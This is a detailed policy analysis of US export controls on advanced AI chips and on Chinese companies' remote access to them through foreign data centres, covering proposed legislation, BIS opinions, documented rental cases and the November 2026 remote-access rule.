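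The bill would still remove the legal obstacle that software associations had raised, which the January draft did not address. The new exceptions would cover both the part of the 1986 law on the content of customers' communications and the part on records about customers. Privacy advocates could reasonably object that a company might give the government a customer's files without a warrant, on suspicion alone. No other bill introduced in Congress later in 2026 appears to contain a general duty to check cloud customers.

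### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control the export, re-export and transfer of items such as AI chips. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Virginia and use it over the internet without the chip leaving the United States. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had taken the view that renting out computing power was not in itself an export.

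The *Remote Access Security Act*, a U.S. House bill, would let the government control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, through a network, from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Department must first determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition can cover American chips in a foreign data centre as well as chips in the United States.

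The bill gives Commerce the power to require licences for foreign entities' remote use of controlled items, so a provider's duties would depend on the rules Commerce wrote. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) is more direct than the text, describing the bill as prohibiting such use without a licence. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules, including their likely economic impact, but would not need the committees' approval.

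Licensing would make identity checks hard to avoid, although the bill never mentions them. If Commerce required a licence for Chinese customers, a provider would have to know which of its customers were Chinese, and perhaps who owned them. The bill's definition of remote access also includes access on a "negligent" basis, so a provider that failed to ask obvious questions could risk a civil penalty. Criminal cases would keep the existing standard of intent. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) told companies to expect to need more due diligence, customer verification and documentation of individual transactions.

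Supporters argue that it makes little sense to stop Chinese companies from buying chips while letting them rent the same ones. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, calls this a "cloud loophole" open to users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill is broader and would let Commerce control access by any foreign person.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that remote access was "a feature of the last policy" rather than a loophole. Nvidia profits from demand for its chips, whoever rents them. Rogelberg reports that Huang also said there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. If he is right, that supports treating the two alike, although a provider can still cut off a renter.

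According to a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace analysis cited by Rogelberg, Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. A strict licensing rule for US data centres could drive the remaining Chinese customers to places where American officials see less of what they do, which is another reason for caution. The bill would let Commerce restrict access in those places too, though enforcement abroad would be harder.

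The idea has had broad support in the House. A similar bill passed there in 2024 but died in the Senate without a vote, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current bill, the Remote Access Security Act, on 7 April 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. On 12 January 2026, Lawler used a fast procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, and 39 members did not vote, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

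The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, sponsored by two Republicans and two Democrats. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, a page from a bill-tracking site, lists the House bill as waiting in the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law by early December 2026. BIS had already issued its November rule on remote access, but that rule does not restrict foreign customers' use of data centres in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce explicit authority to restrict that use. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends, its supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

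## Export controls and rented chips before November 2026

US export rules limit who can receive an advanced AI chip, but until November 2026 they did little to limit who could use one over a network. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips rented them abroad, often in Southeast Asia. In the documented cases, the providers generally knew who the customer was, and no law required them to refuse service.

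A seller needed a licence to send the chips to China. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it also needed one to supply a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5" (the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China). ByteDance therefore could not equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company could import the same chips without one and rent them to ByteDance.

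### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

The distinction goes back to a letter BIS wrote to a company that had asked in October 2008 how the export rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that the rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. BIS wrote that the provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and that it was not the exporter of results a foreign customer calculated and took home.

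The letter left several duties in place. A provider that sent a customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals and technical advice, would be exporting them. It would need a licence if it knew its service would directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or help with missiles in certain countries. But a provider that can't see what its customers run will seldom know this. Treasury sanctions applied separately, so a provider still had a reason to screen names.

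BIS also limited its answer to the facts in the company's request, which described customers who stored data or ran "pre-determined programs" on a shifting pool of machines. Because nobody could tell which machine in the pool a given user had reached, BIS waived a rule that barred nationals of Iran, Cuba and three other countries from using certain exported computers. A customer that rents 32 identified racks for months is in a very different position, but the letter's main argument, that nothing is shipped, applies equally to that customer. BIS did not use the difference to restrict rentals before 2026.

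BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that a foreign customer uses on an American server without downloading it. Because the customer only sends in data and receives results, BIS found no export of software, though it warned that technology might still be exported. National Law Review cautioned that some cloud services quietly load part of their program onto the user's computer to run faster, which is an export.

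These letters gave BIS's view of particular facts, and lawyers noticed early how few situations they covered. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) observed that BIS had made the user of a cloud service, not the provider, responsible for compliance. That approach was reasonable when the concern was an engineer storing controlled drawings on a foreign server, but it was of little use to the US government once the concern became the computing power itself, because the user was then a company in Shanghai.

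Chinese companies were using the gap well before the best-known cases. In 2019 the United States blacklisted iFlytek, a voice-recognition company, barring it from buying American chips. iFlytek could still rent them, and it paid other companies for access to Nvidia's A100, according to employees cited in *Loopholes help Chinese companies get US chips*.

### INF Tech's servers in Jakarta

The clearest case involves INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. The Wall Street Journal traced its chips in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes the reporting. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a California company that builds AI servers. Aivres sold 32 server racks, each holding 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million.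 By October 2025, Indosat had the 2,304 chips installed at its Jakarta site for INF Tech to use.

PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that the racks went on to China. This is probably a misreading, because the Journal's headline, reproduced in The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025), places the chips in Indonesia. The deal's legality depends on the location, because shipping the racks to Shanghai would have required a licence, but giving users there remote access did not.

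Indosat knew INF Tech would be its customer before buying anything, because it waited for INF Tech to sign first. Aivres also knew, because it had found INF Tech for Indosat. Representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder Qi Yuan heads the AI institute, reportedly sat in on the negotiations. Nvidia said its compliance team clears its partners before they receive shipments, which leaves open whether Nvidia knew who would use these racks.

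An identity check would not have changed the outcome, because Indosat already had the customer's real name and neither INF Tech nor Fudan was on the Entity List. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US rules. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that American and Chinese customers face the same regulation and that "if it clears all the regulations, we support it". INF Tech said it does no military research.

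Commerce's 2024 identity proposal would not have covered the deal either. Indosat owned its machines, so it was neither an American provider nor a reseller of one. Checking the founder's nationality might even have reassured people, because Qi is an American citizen. A provider has to check where INF Tech is headquartered to recognise it as a Chinese customer.

Aivres is a harder case than INF Tech. PC Gamer reports that Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Asia Times describes Aivres as Inspur's American subsidiary and notes that Aivres is not on the list. In September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, then suspended the change until November 2026 as part of trade talks with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review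 and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Inspur's reported one-third stake would have been below that threshold anyway.

### ByteDance in Malaysia

Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) describes a much larger plan, again first reported by the Journal. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, would buy about 500 Blackwell systems from Aivres and run them in Malaysia for ByteDance. The systems would contain roughly 36,000 chips, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. The Decoder reports that ByteDance was also in talks over more than 7,000 chips at a site in Indonesia.

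Aolani, like ByteDance's American suppliers, already knew who its customer was. That knowledge matters only if somebody can use it to refuse the customer or tell a government. US law did not require Malaysian and Indonesian providers to do either.

The practice also extended beyond Southeast Asia. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* (2025) relays a Barron's report that Tencent was a client of Datasection, a Tokyo company buying Blackwell chips for data centres in Japan and Australia. Both countries are US allies with their own export controls.

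Some customers did not connect from China. Fortune (2025) recounts a Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and carry the models home. A log of IP addresses, which Executive Order 13984 called for providers to keep, might have shown only Malaysian connections, so a signed contract with the engineers' employer would have been much better evidence.

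### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Identity checks might have done more in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, though mainly if its suppliers had made them. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. But company filings in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) show that the company dates from 2015, when it was called 7Road International, and took its present name in March 2023. It had no revenue in 2023 and $294 million in 2024, while its assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion.

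Its owner on paper is Swiftdata, another Singapore company, set up in October 2023. The same two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both firms. A supplier that asked for directors' names would have received two genuine local ones and might have stopped there. It would have done better to ask how a company with no revenue could pay for billions of dollars' worth of servers.

Internal records reviewed by Reuters repeatedly list Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, as a customer, according to the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times as *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Two entries from March 2025 show refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, under an agreement running to March 2028.

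Both deposits work out at about $3.45 million per unit. The same records show Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordering 249 newer Blackwell modules from Aivres at about $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with additional components. If the units are similar, Alibaba's deposits roughly equalled the full price of the hardware it was renting. An official reading those contracts could reasonably ask whether this was a rental or a purchase in Megaspeed's name, which would have needed a licence. The records do not show which it was. Some entries overlap, and Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who ultimately used the equipment or whether anybody held the necessary licences.

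Megaspeed presumably knew that Apex belonged to Alibaba. An outsider relying on standard checks might not have found out, because Apex is registered in Singapore. The usual 25 percent test for beneficial owners might not have helped either, since Alibaba's shares are widely held and no individual may own that much. A rule meant to catch this customer has to require providers to ask who the ultimate parent company is and where it is based.

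Some chips were also allegedly shipped to China. Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, reports that police searched the company's Indonesian arm earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request. They found no chips, only racks that nobody seemed to have unpacked. A senior Indonesian official said investigators believe that much of the hardware went on to China, possibly by private jet. The official is anonymous and the police declined to comment, so the claim that the racks were empty is better supported than the claim about where the chips went. If the allegation is true, checking cloud customers would have been useless because there was no cloud service to check. Detecting the diversion required counting the chips on site.

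The United States added Megaspeed and several of its units to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026). Within days DayOne, a data-centre company that had leased 18 megawatts of capacity to the Megaspeed unit Speedmatrix, told its lenders that it was ending the contracts (*DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*, 2026). Companies that know who their customers are can therefore act quickly once a customer is listed, even in places like Singapore, whose government says it does not enforce American export rules.

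### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to deal with offshore data centres. On 15 January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies were largely exempt from licensing. Most other countries, including Indonesia and Malaysia, could expect approval within limits, and China and similar countries could expect refusal. Miller & Chevalier write that the rule was also meant to restrict China's access to computing power in data centres abroad.

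It mainly set conditions on buying chips. A buyer in a middle-tier country could import a modest amount each year without a licence, up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP, a measure used in US export controls, is a chip's operation rate multiplied by the bit length of the operation. To import more, the buyer needed either a licence that counted against a national quota or approval as a "validated end user". Approved data centres had to meet security standards and report to BIS. A company from an allied country that wanted a single approval for sites around the world had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in allied countries and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

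Indosat's order shows what this would have meant in practice. A Blackwell chip in one of its racks performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 40,000. The whole order comes to

$$2{,}304 \times 40{,}000 \approx 92 \text{ million TPP},$$

more than three times the yearly allowance. Indosat would have had to apply to the US government, or have somebody apply on its behalf, and the government could have asked who the chips were for.

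Applications for Indonesia started from a presumption of approval, so Tom's Hardware overstates the case when it says that the rule would have prevented the deal. According to PC Gamer, a former assistant secretary of commerce told the Journal, more cautiously, that the rule would have let the government examine the companies buying chips as well as the exporter. An official who saw INF Tech's name might have refused the licence or attached conditions to it. The rule would have had less effect on chips that a data centre already owned, because the operator would not have needed to apply for them.

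As written, the rule bound exporters and data centres that accepted its approvals, but in practice nobody had to follow its new licensing system. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to start, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026. A former official complained to the Journal that the government was now "pushing it on the companies to do their own due diligence".

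A companion rule of January 2025 survived. It tightened the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make on the firms whose designs they produce, and it included a binding "Know Your Customer" vetting form. The form is meant to stop a Chinese designer from having advanced chips made under another company's name, and it does not cover who rents a finished chip.

### Warning signs for sellers and cloud companies

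On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance on chips that train AI models. BIS warned that a seller might need a licence to supply these chips to a foreign cloud company if the seller knew that the company would use them to train models for a customer headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered Americans who helped with such training and cloud companies that transferred their chips to someone else for that purpose.

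This extended the exception in the 2009 letter to AI. It did not apply to ordinary commercial rentals, so an INF Tech model for banks or hospitals was not covered unless somebody had reason to suspect another use. A provider that never asked what a customer was doing would rarely learn enough to trigger the licence requirement, although deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence.

A second document listed warning signs of diversion, including a buyer that had appeared only after the chip controls of October 2022, an address that didn't suit the business, and a data centre without the power or cooling to run what it had ordered. BIS advised sellers to look into a new customer's ownership before shipping.

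Companies were not legally required to follow the list, but the rules behind it were binding, and BIS could treat a seller that ignored an obvious warning sign as having known the truth. Megaspeed, with its new name and sudden wealth, matched at least one of the signs. Yet the records Reuters reviewed include a Speedmatrix order to Aivres for $804 million of Blackwell modules, dated July 2025, two months after the guidance came out. Reuters could not confirm delivery, but the guidance evidently did not deter the companies from agreeing to the deal.

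### Licences for China in January 2026

In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed its policy on selling some advanced chips directly to China. BIS had refused these licences by default. According to Miller & Chevalier, it now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets conditions on security, testing and production. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP just under 16,000, but a Blackwell chip does not.

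The security conditions include a form of KYC. To get a licence, an applicant must certify that the Chinese recipient will check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. BIS was thus worried about a Chinese cloud company renting American chips to somebody BIS would not have licensed, such as a military laboratory. The condition's value depends on how well an American exporter can judge a Chinese company's checks, and on whether BIS can inspect them later. China already requires cloud providers to register customers' real names, so the recipient would probably have the records, but getting it to show them to an American official could be difficult.

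A Chinese company that bought H200s under licence had to control who logged in to them, while US export rules let a Malaysian company rent out much faster Blackwell chips without making any checks. According to The Decoder, China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent that month, but these companies still had good reason to rent abroad because they could not import Blackwell chips.

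### The draft withdrawn in March 2026

Commerce then considered a much broader draft rule, which would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world and let officials question every large foreign data centre about its customers. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports, from a notice on a government website, that the review ended on 13 March 2026 with the draft withdrawn. The notice gave no reason, and an official described the discussions as preliminary. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* attributes the withdrawal to objections from the American AI industry. The draft was never binding and, because it was not a published proposal, did not serve as guidance either.

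In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that dropping the Diffusion Rule had left the older restrictions in force, including the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China. The reminder concerned companies that buy chips, not those that rent them. By late August Commerce was working on a narrower rule aimed at remote access through countries such as Thailand and Singapore. Tom's Hardware noted doubts about whether the department had the authority to issue it, since the Remote Access Security Act, which would have settled the question, was still pending in the Senate.

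## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

The narrower rule that Commerce was preparing in August 2026 took effect on 19 November. A supplier of advanced AI chips now needs a US licence if it knows the chips will go into a foreign data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. A customer counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, even if the rental contract is in the name of a firm in Singapore or Ireland.

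BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which binds companies before the public has commented on it. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and BIS can still revise the text. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. Although BIS did not write the rule, it will have to interpret the wording and decide the licence applications.

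### How the licence requirement works

The requirement is in section 744.24, a new part of the export regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as an end-use control, which requires a licence for a shipment because of how the buyer will use the goods. It applies to anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a licence if they know at the time that the chips are for a data centre providing more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China.

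Read literally, the test applies to the data centre as a whole, not just to the chips in the shipment. If an operator already rents more than the limit to Chinese companies, its next order could need a licence even when the chips are for a Japanese bank. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

The rule does not treat a login from Shanghai to a server in Jakarta as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) finds that the rule "materially narrows" the position BIS took on cloud services in 2009 and 2014 without fully overturning it. The rule requires a licence for supplying the chips, which BIS already had clear power to control. That is probably why BIS could act before Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act. It also explains the rule's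 largest gap, which is that a chip that stays in Virginia is never exported and so needs no licence. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The rule still applies if an operator finds Chinese customers after its chips arrive. Under US export law, a change in who uses an item, or what they use it for, is a transfer within a country even if the item never moves. Morrison Foerster explains that section 744.24 covers such changes and binds whoever has the chips at the time, including a company that had no part in the original sale. An operator in Australia that bought its chips for local universities would therefore need a licence before renting more than the limit to Tencent.

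The section covers the chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Foreign-made products normally fall outside US export rules if only a small share of their value comes from controlled American parts. That exception does not apply here, so building an American chip into a foreign server doesn't free it from the rule.

"Knowledge" has its usual meaning in export law, which includes awareness of a high probability. Under the 2018 Act, the maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For an order as large as the one for INF Tech's servers in Jakarta, the maximum would be about $200 million. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

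### What 12 million TPP means in chips

BIS introduced TPP in October 2023, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), to compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers can usually do about twice as many operations per second as it can with 16-bit numbers, because each one is simpler. TPP offsets this by multiplying the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits. If the results differ, the highest one counts. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

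$$989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800 \text{ TPP}, \qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}.$$

The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but its TPP is the same, so TPP avoids the ambiguity over number formats in the cluster test of President Biden's AI order.

| Nvidia chip | Peak speed used (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips at the limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
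| H100 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,800 | 760 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 5,000 at 8 bits | 40,000 | 300 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 |

Blackwell chips often come in racks of 72. A customer could rent four racks of the older version and stay just under the limit. The Ultra version reaches the limit with fewer chips because it is faster with 4-bit numbers, which are mostly useful for running finished models. It is no faster at 8 bits, so the measure somewhat overstates its advantage for a company that trains at that precision.

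The best-known rentals were far larger than the limit. INF Tech's 2,304 chips total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times as much, and the 36,000 chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia total 1.4 billion TPP.

Biden's order set its reporting threshold at $10^{26}$ operations in a single training run. The new rule limits the computing capacity available to a customer, regardless of how the customer uses it. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. The order's separate cluster test required about 100,000 such chips, over 130 times as many. Biden's officials wanted reports on the few largest training runs, whereas the new rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from renting even medium-sized clusters without permission.

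Renting 760 H100s for a year at two dollars per chip-hour costs about $13 million, so the rule leaves out the small accounts that ordinary hackers use. But it covers many companies that are nowhere near training a leading model.

TPP is easier to apply than a count of total operations because an operator can calculate it from the contract before the customer runs anything. However, TPP does not reflect how long the customer has the chips. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit, although it could do very little training in two days.

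### Adding up the capacity

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could put 700 H100s in each of two neighbouring buildings and claim that neither exceeded the limit.

Large cloud companies routinely connect their sites, so they may have to add up Chinese customers' capacity across a region or more. It is less clear what happens when the customer makes the connection. A developer could rent chips from two unrelated operators and use its own software to train one model across both. The operators would not be balancing work between them and might not know about each other's contracts.

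Law firms also describe the limit differently. Morrison Foerster writes of computing power provided to "companies", which suggests that the computing power of all Chinese customers at a site is added together. Wiley's summary refers to "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, together they have 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit, but each has less than 1.6 million. A provider with many small Chinese customers therefore needs to know which reading is right. Morrison Foerster lists both the threshold and the way computing power is totalled as subjects for public comments.

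### Finding the ultimate parent

Checks under bank rules and Commerce's 2024 proposal start with whoever opens the account and are meant to identify the individuals behind it. Section 744.24 requires the operator to trace the customer's corporate group up to its ultimate parent company. A director's passport or a genuine address in Singapore does little to identify that parent.

Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* traces the test to November 2023, when BIS first applied it to buyers of advanced chips. The November 2026 rule also applies it to a data centre's tenants.

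The headquarters test covers tenants that ordinary identity checks could miss, such as INF Tech, whose founder is American, and Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. It can also cover companies that few people would think of as Chinese. A German carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary apparently meets the test if it has its own headquarters there.

A passage of the rule quoted by CyberScoop requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This requirement is broader than the headquarters test. A Singapore company with a 40 percent Chinese shareholder and no parent company would probably not meet that test, but the operator must still look into the shareholder. If the operator then learns that managers in Beijing make all the decisions,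 it has reason to doubt that the company's headquarters are really in Singapore.

Whether a company needs a licence depends on what it knows, so operators appear to have a lot of freedom in choosing their evidence. Commerce's 2024 proposal, by contrast, listed the details to collect and required a yearly certification. A company register may name only the immediate shareholder, so an operator might ask for audited group accounts or a signed chart of the whole group. This is usually easy for a subsidiary of a listed company. It is much harder for a joint venture owned half by a Chinese company and half by a Malaysian one, because the venture may have no obvious ultimate parent.

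In *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026), the law firm Parker Poe discussed BIS's suspended rule on companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. It found that no commercial screening tool could add up stakes held by companies on different lists, and warned that European data-protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law might forbid obtaining the ownership data. The screening problem matters less for the headquarters test, which doesn't require adding up shareholdings, but an operator could still have a customer that says it is not allowed to answer.

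BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension of the ownership rule until 10 January 2027. Until then, a foreign data centre's customer that is 60 percent owned by a listed company does not inherit its parent's listing. If the parent is Chinese, the customer will probably still meet the headquarters test.

### A subsidiary and a reseller

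Suppose an operator in Osaka runs two data centres that share workloads. A Singapore software company rents 160 Blackwell chips at one. A reseller in Seoul leases 200 at the other, rents 150 of them to a firm in Dublin and divides the remaining 50 among Korean customers. The Singapore and Dublin companies belong to an AI developer in Hangzhou, whose largest shareholder holds a 15 percent stake.

| Contract with the operator | Who uses the chips | Ultimate parent | Chips | TPP towards the limit |
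|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Singapore company | Singapore company | Hangzhou | 160 | 6.4 million |
| Seoul reseller | Dublin firm | Hangzhou | 150 | 6.0 million |
| Seoul reseller | Korean customers | South Korea | 50 | 0 |
| Total | | | 360 | 12.4 million |

A bank-style check would find nothing wrong with either contract. Both companies exist, their directors have valid passports and no individual owns a quarter of the Hangzhou developer. If the operator asks about ultimate parents, it learns that the Singapore company is Chinese-owned. But 6.4 million TPP is well below the limit, so the operator might not investigate further.

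The operator discovers the rest only if the reseller names its own customers. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" Chinese companies, and "for" probably includes chips that reach them through a middleman. Because the sites are linked, the total is 12.4 million TPP. If the operator orders more servers and tells the manufacturer about these customers, the manufacturer needs a licence to supply them. If the Dublin firm signed up after the chips were already in Osaka, the operator may also need a licence because of the change of use. The Hangzhou group could solve the problem by giving up ten chips, which would reduce the total to exactly 12 million.

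If the reseller refuses to name its customers, the operator may not know about the Dublin firm. The operator's position is much weaker if it had good reason to suspect a Chinese user and chose not to ask. A sensible contract would require the reseller to disclose each large customer's ultimate parent and the number of chips it uses, and to report any change. The manufacturer may know only what the operator tells it, so the operator's customer records are now useful to its suppliers as well as to the police.

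### The exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show each user. Stan reports that the exception covers systems used by online shops and social media companies. ByteDance, which created TikTok, and Alibaba, which runs online shops, could benefit greatly because both use such systems on a very large scale.

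The exception depends on what the customer is doing, and infrastructure providers have trouble seeing that. The same chips can train a video recommender one month and a chatbot the next. Researchers have built classifiers to recognise training, but did not design them to tell one commercial model from another.

An operator could ask for a written statement of purpose and the right to inspect the work. India already makes cloud companies record why customers hire their services, but a false answer there does not in itself benefit the customer. Under the US rule, the answer may decide whether the chips need a licence, so a Chinese developer has a strong incentive to describe its work as recommendation. Unless BIS explains what evidence it expects, operators will probably have to rely heavily on the customer's word.

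### Existing customers and past deals

Many data centres already had Chinese tenants when the rule came out. Those providing them with more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster reports that a data centre that continues without one after that may "face future export restrictions". These would affect future supplies because the exporter has already delivered the existing chips. Operators that plan to grow or need spare parts therefore have more to lose than those content to run their current chips until they wear out, although BIS might also treat a new contract with a Chinese tenant as a change of use.

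Chips already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate grace period. They must arrive by 21 December 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the *No Red Flags* article.

The rule also comments on the legal status of earlier deals involving data centres with Chinese remote users. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable" and tells companies to reassess their enforcement risk. BIS's own letters of 2009 and 2014 give operators a good defence.

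Under the older headquarters requirement, as Hogan Lovells describes it, an exporter needed a licence for chips "destined to or for" a Chinese company. If an operator ordered servers only after a Chinese customer had signed a contract for all of them, BIS could argue that the chips were for that customer even though the operator kept legal ownership. The argument would be strongest where the customer paid roughly the full price of the hardware in advance, as the deposits in Megaspeed's records suggest Alibaba's subsidiary may have done. It would be weak against an ordinary cloud company that bought chips for general use and later rented some to a Chinese firm.

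Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* explains that earlier BIS guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using and servicing chips that had reached them contrary to that guidance. This relief was to last only "until further notice", and BIS did not define who counted as a bona fide operator. A company that relied on it could not be sure it qualified, and now has to consider whether the new rule has changed who does.

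### Licences for five more countries

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. The rule attributes "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to these countries. The licence requirement lets US officials ask who will use the chips before the chips are shipped, which officials could not do when Indosat bought its servers for INF Tech. It can also help counter smuggling, which checks on cloud customers cannot detect.

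Morrison Foerster reports that the licence requirement excludes companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The exporter must report shipments made under this exclusion, monthly according to Stan. An American cloud company can therefore equip a site in Malaysia without applying for this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exclusion does not appear to extend to section 744.24, so the American company would still have to trace its Chinese tenants and count their chips.

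Stan writes that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or additions to the Entity List. This gives Malaysia or Thailand a reason to supervise its own data centres, but it could also push a government to enforce an American test that is not in its own law.

Another part of the rule makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to treat a designer's product as exempt from the strictest controls. How much harder depends partly on where the designer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. That location now matters for companies that design chips as well as those that rent them.

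### The first weeks

Suppliers went further than the rule required. The rule allows sales to Southeast Asia under licence, but Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers the customers had already ordered. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

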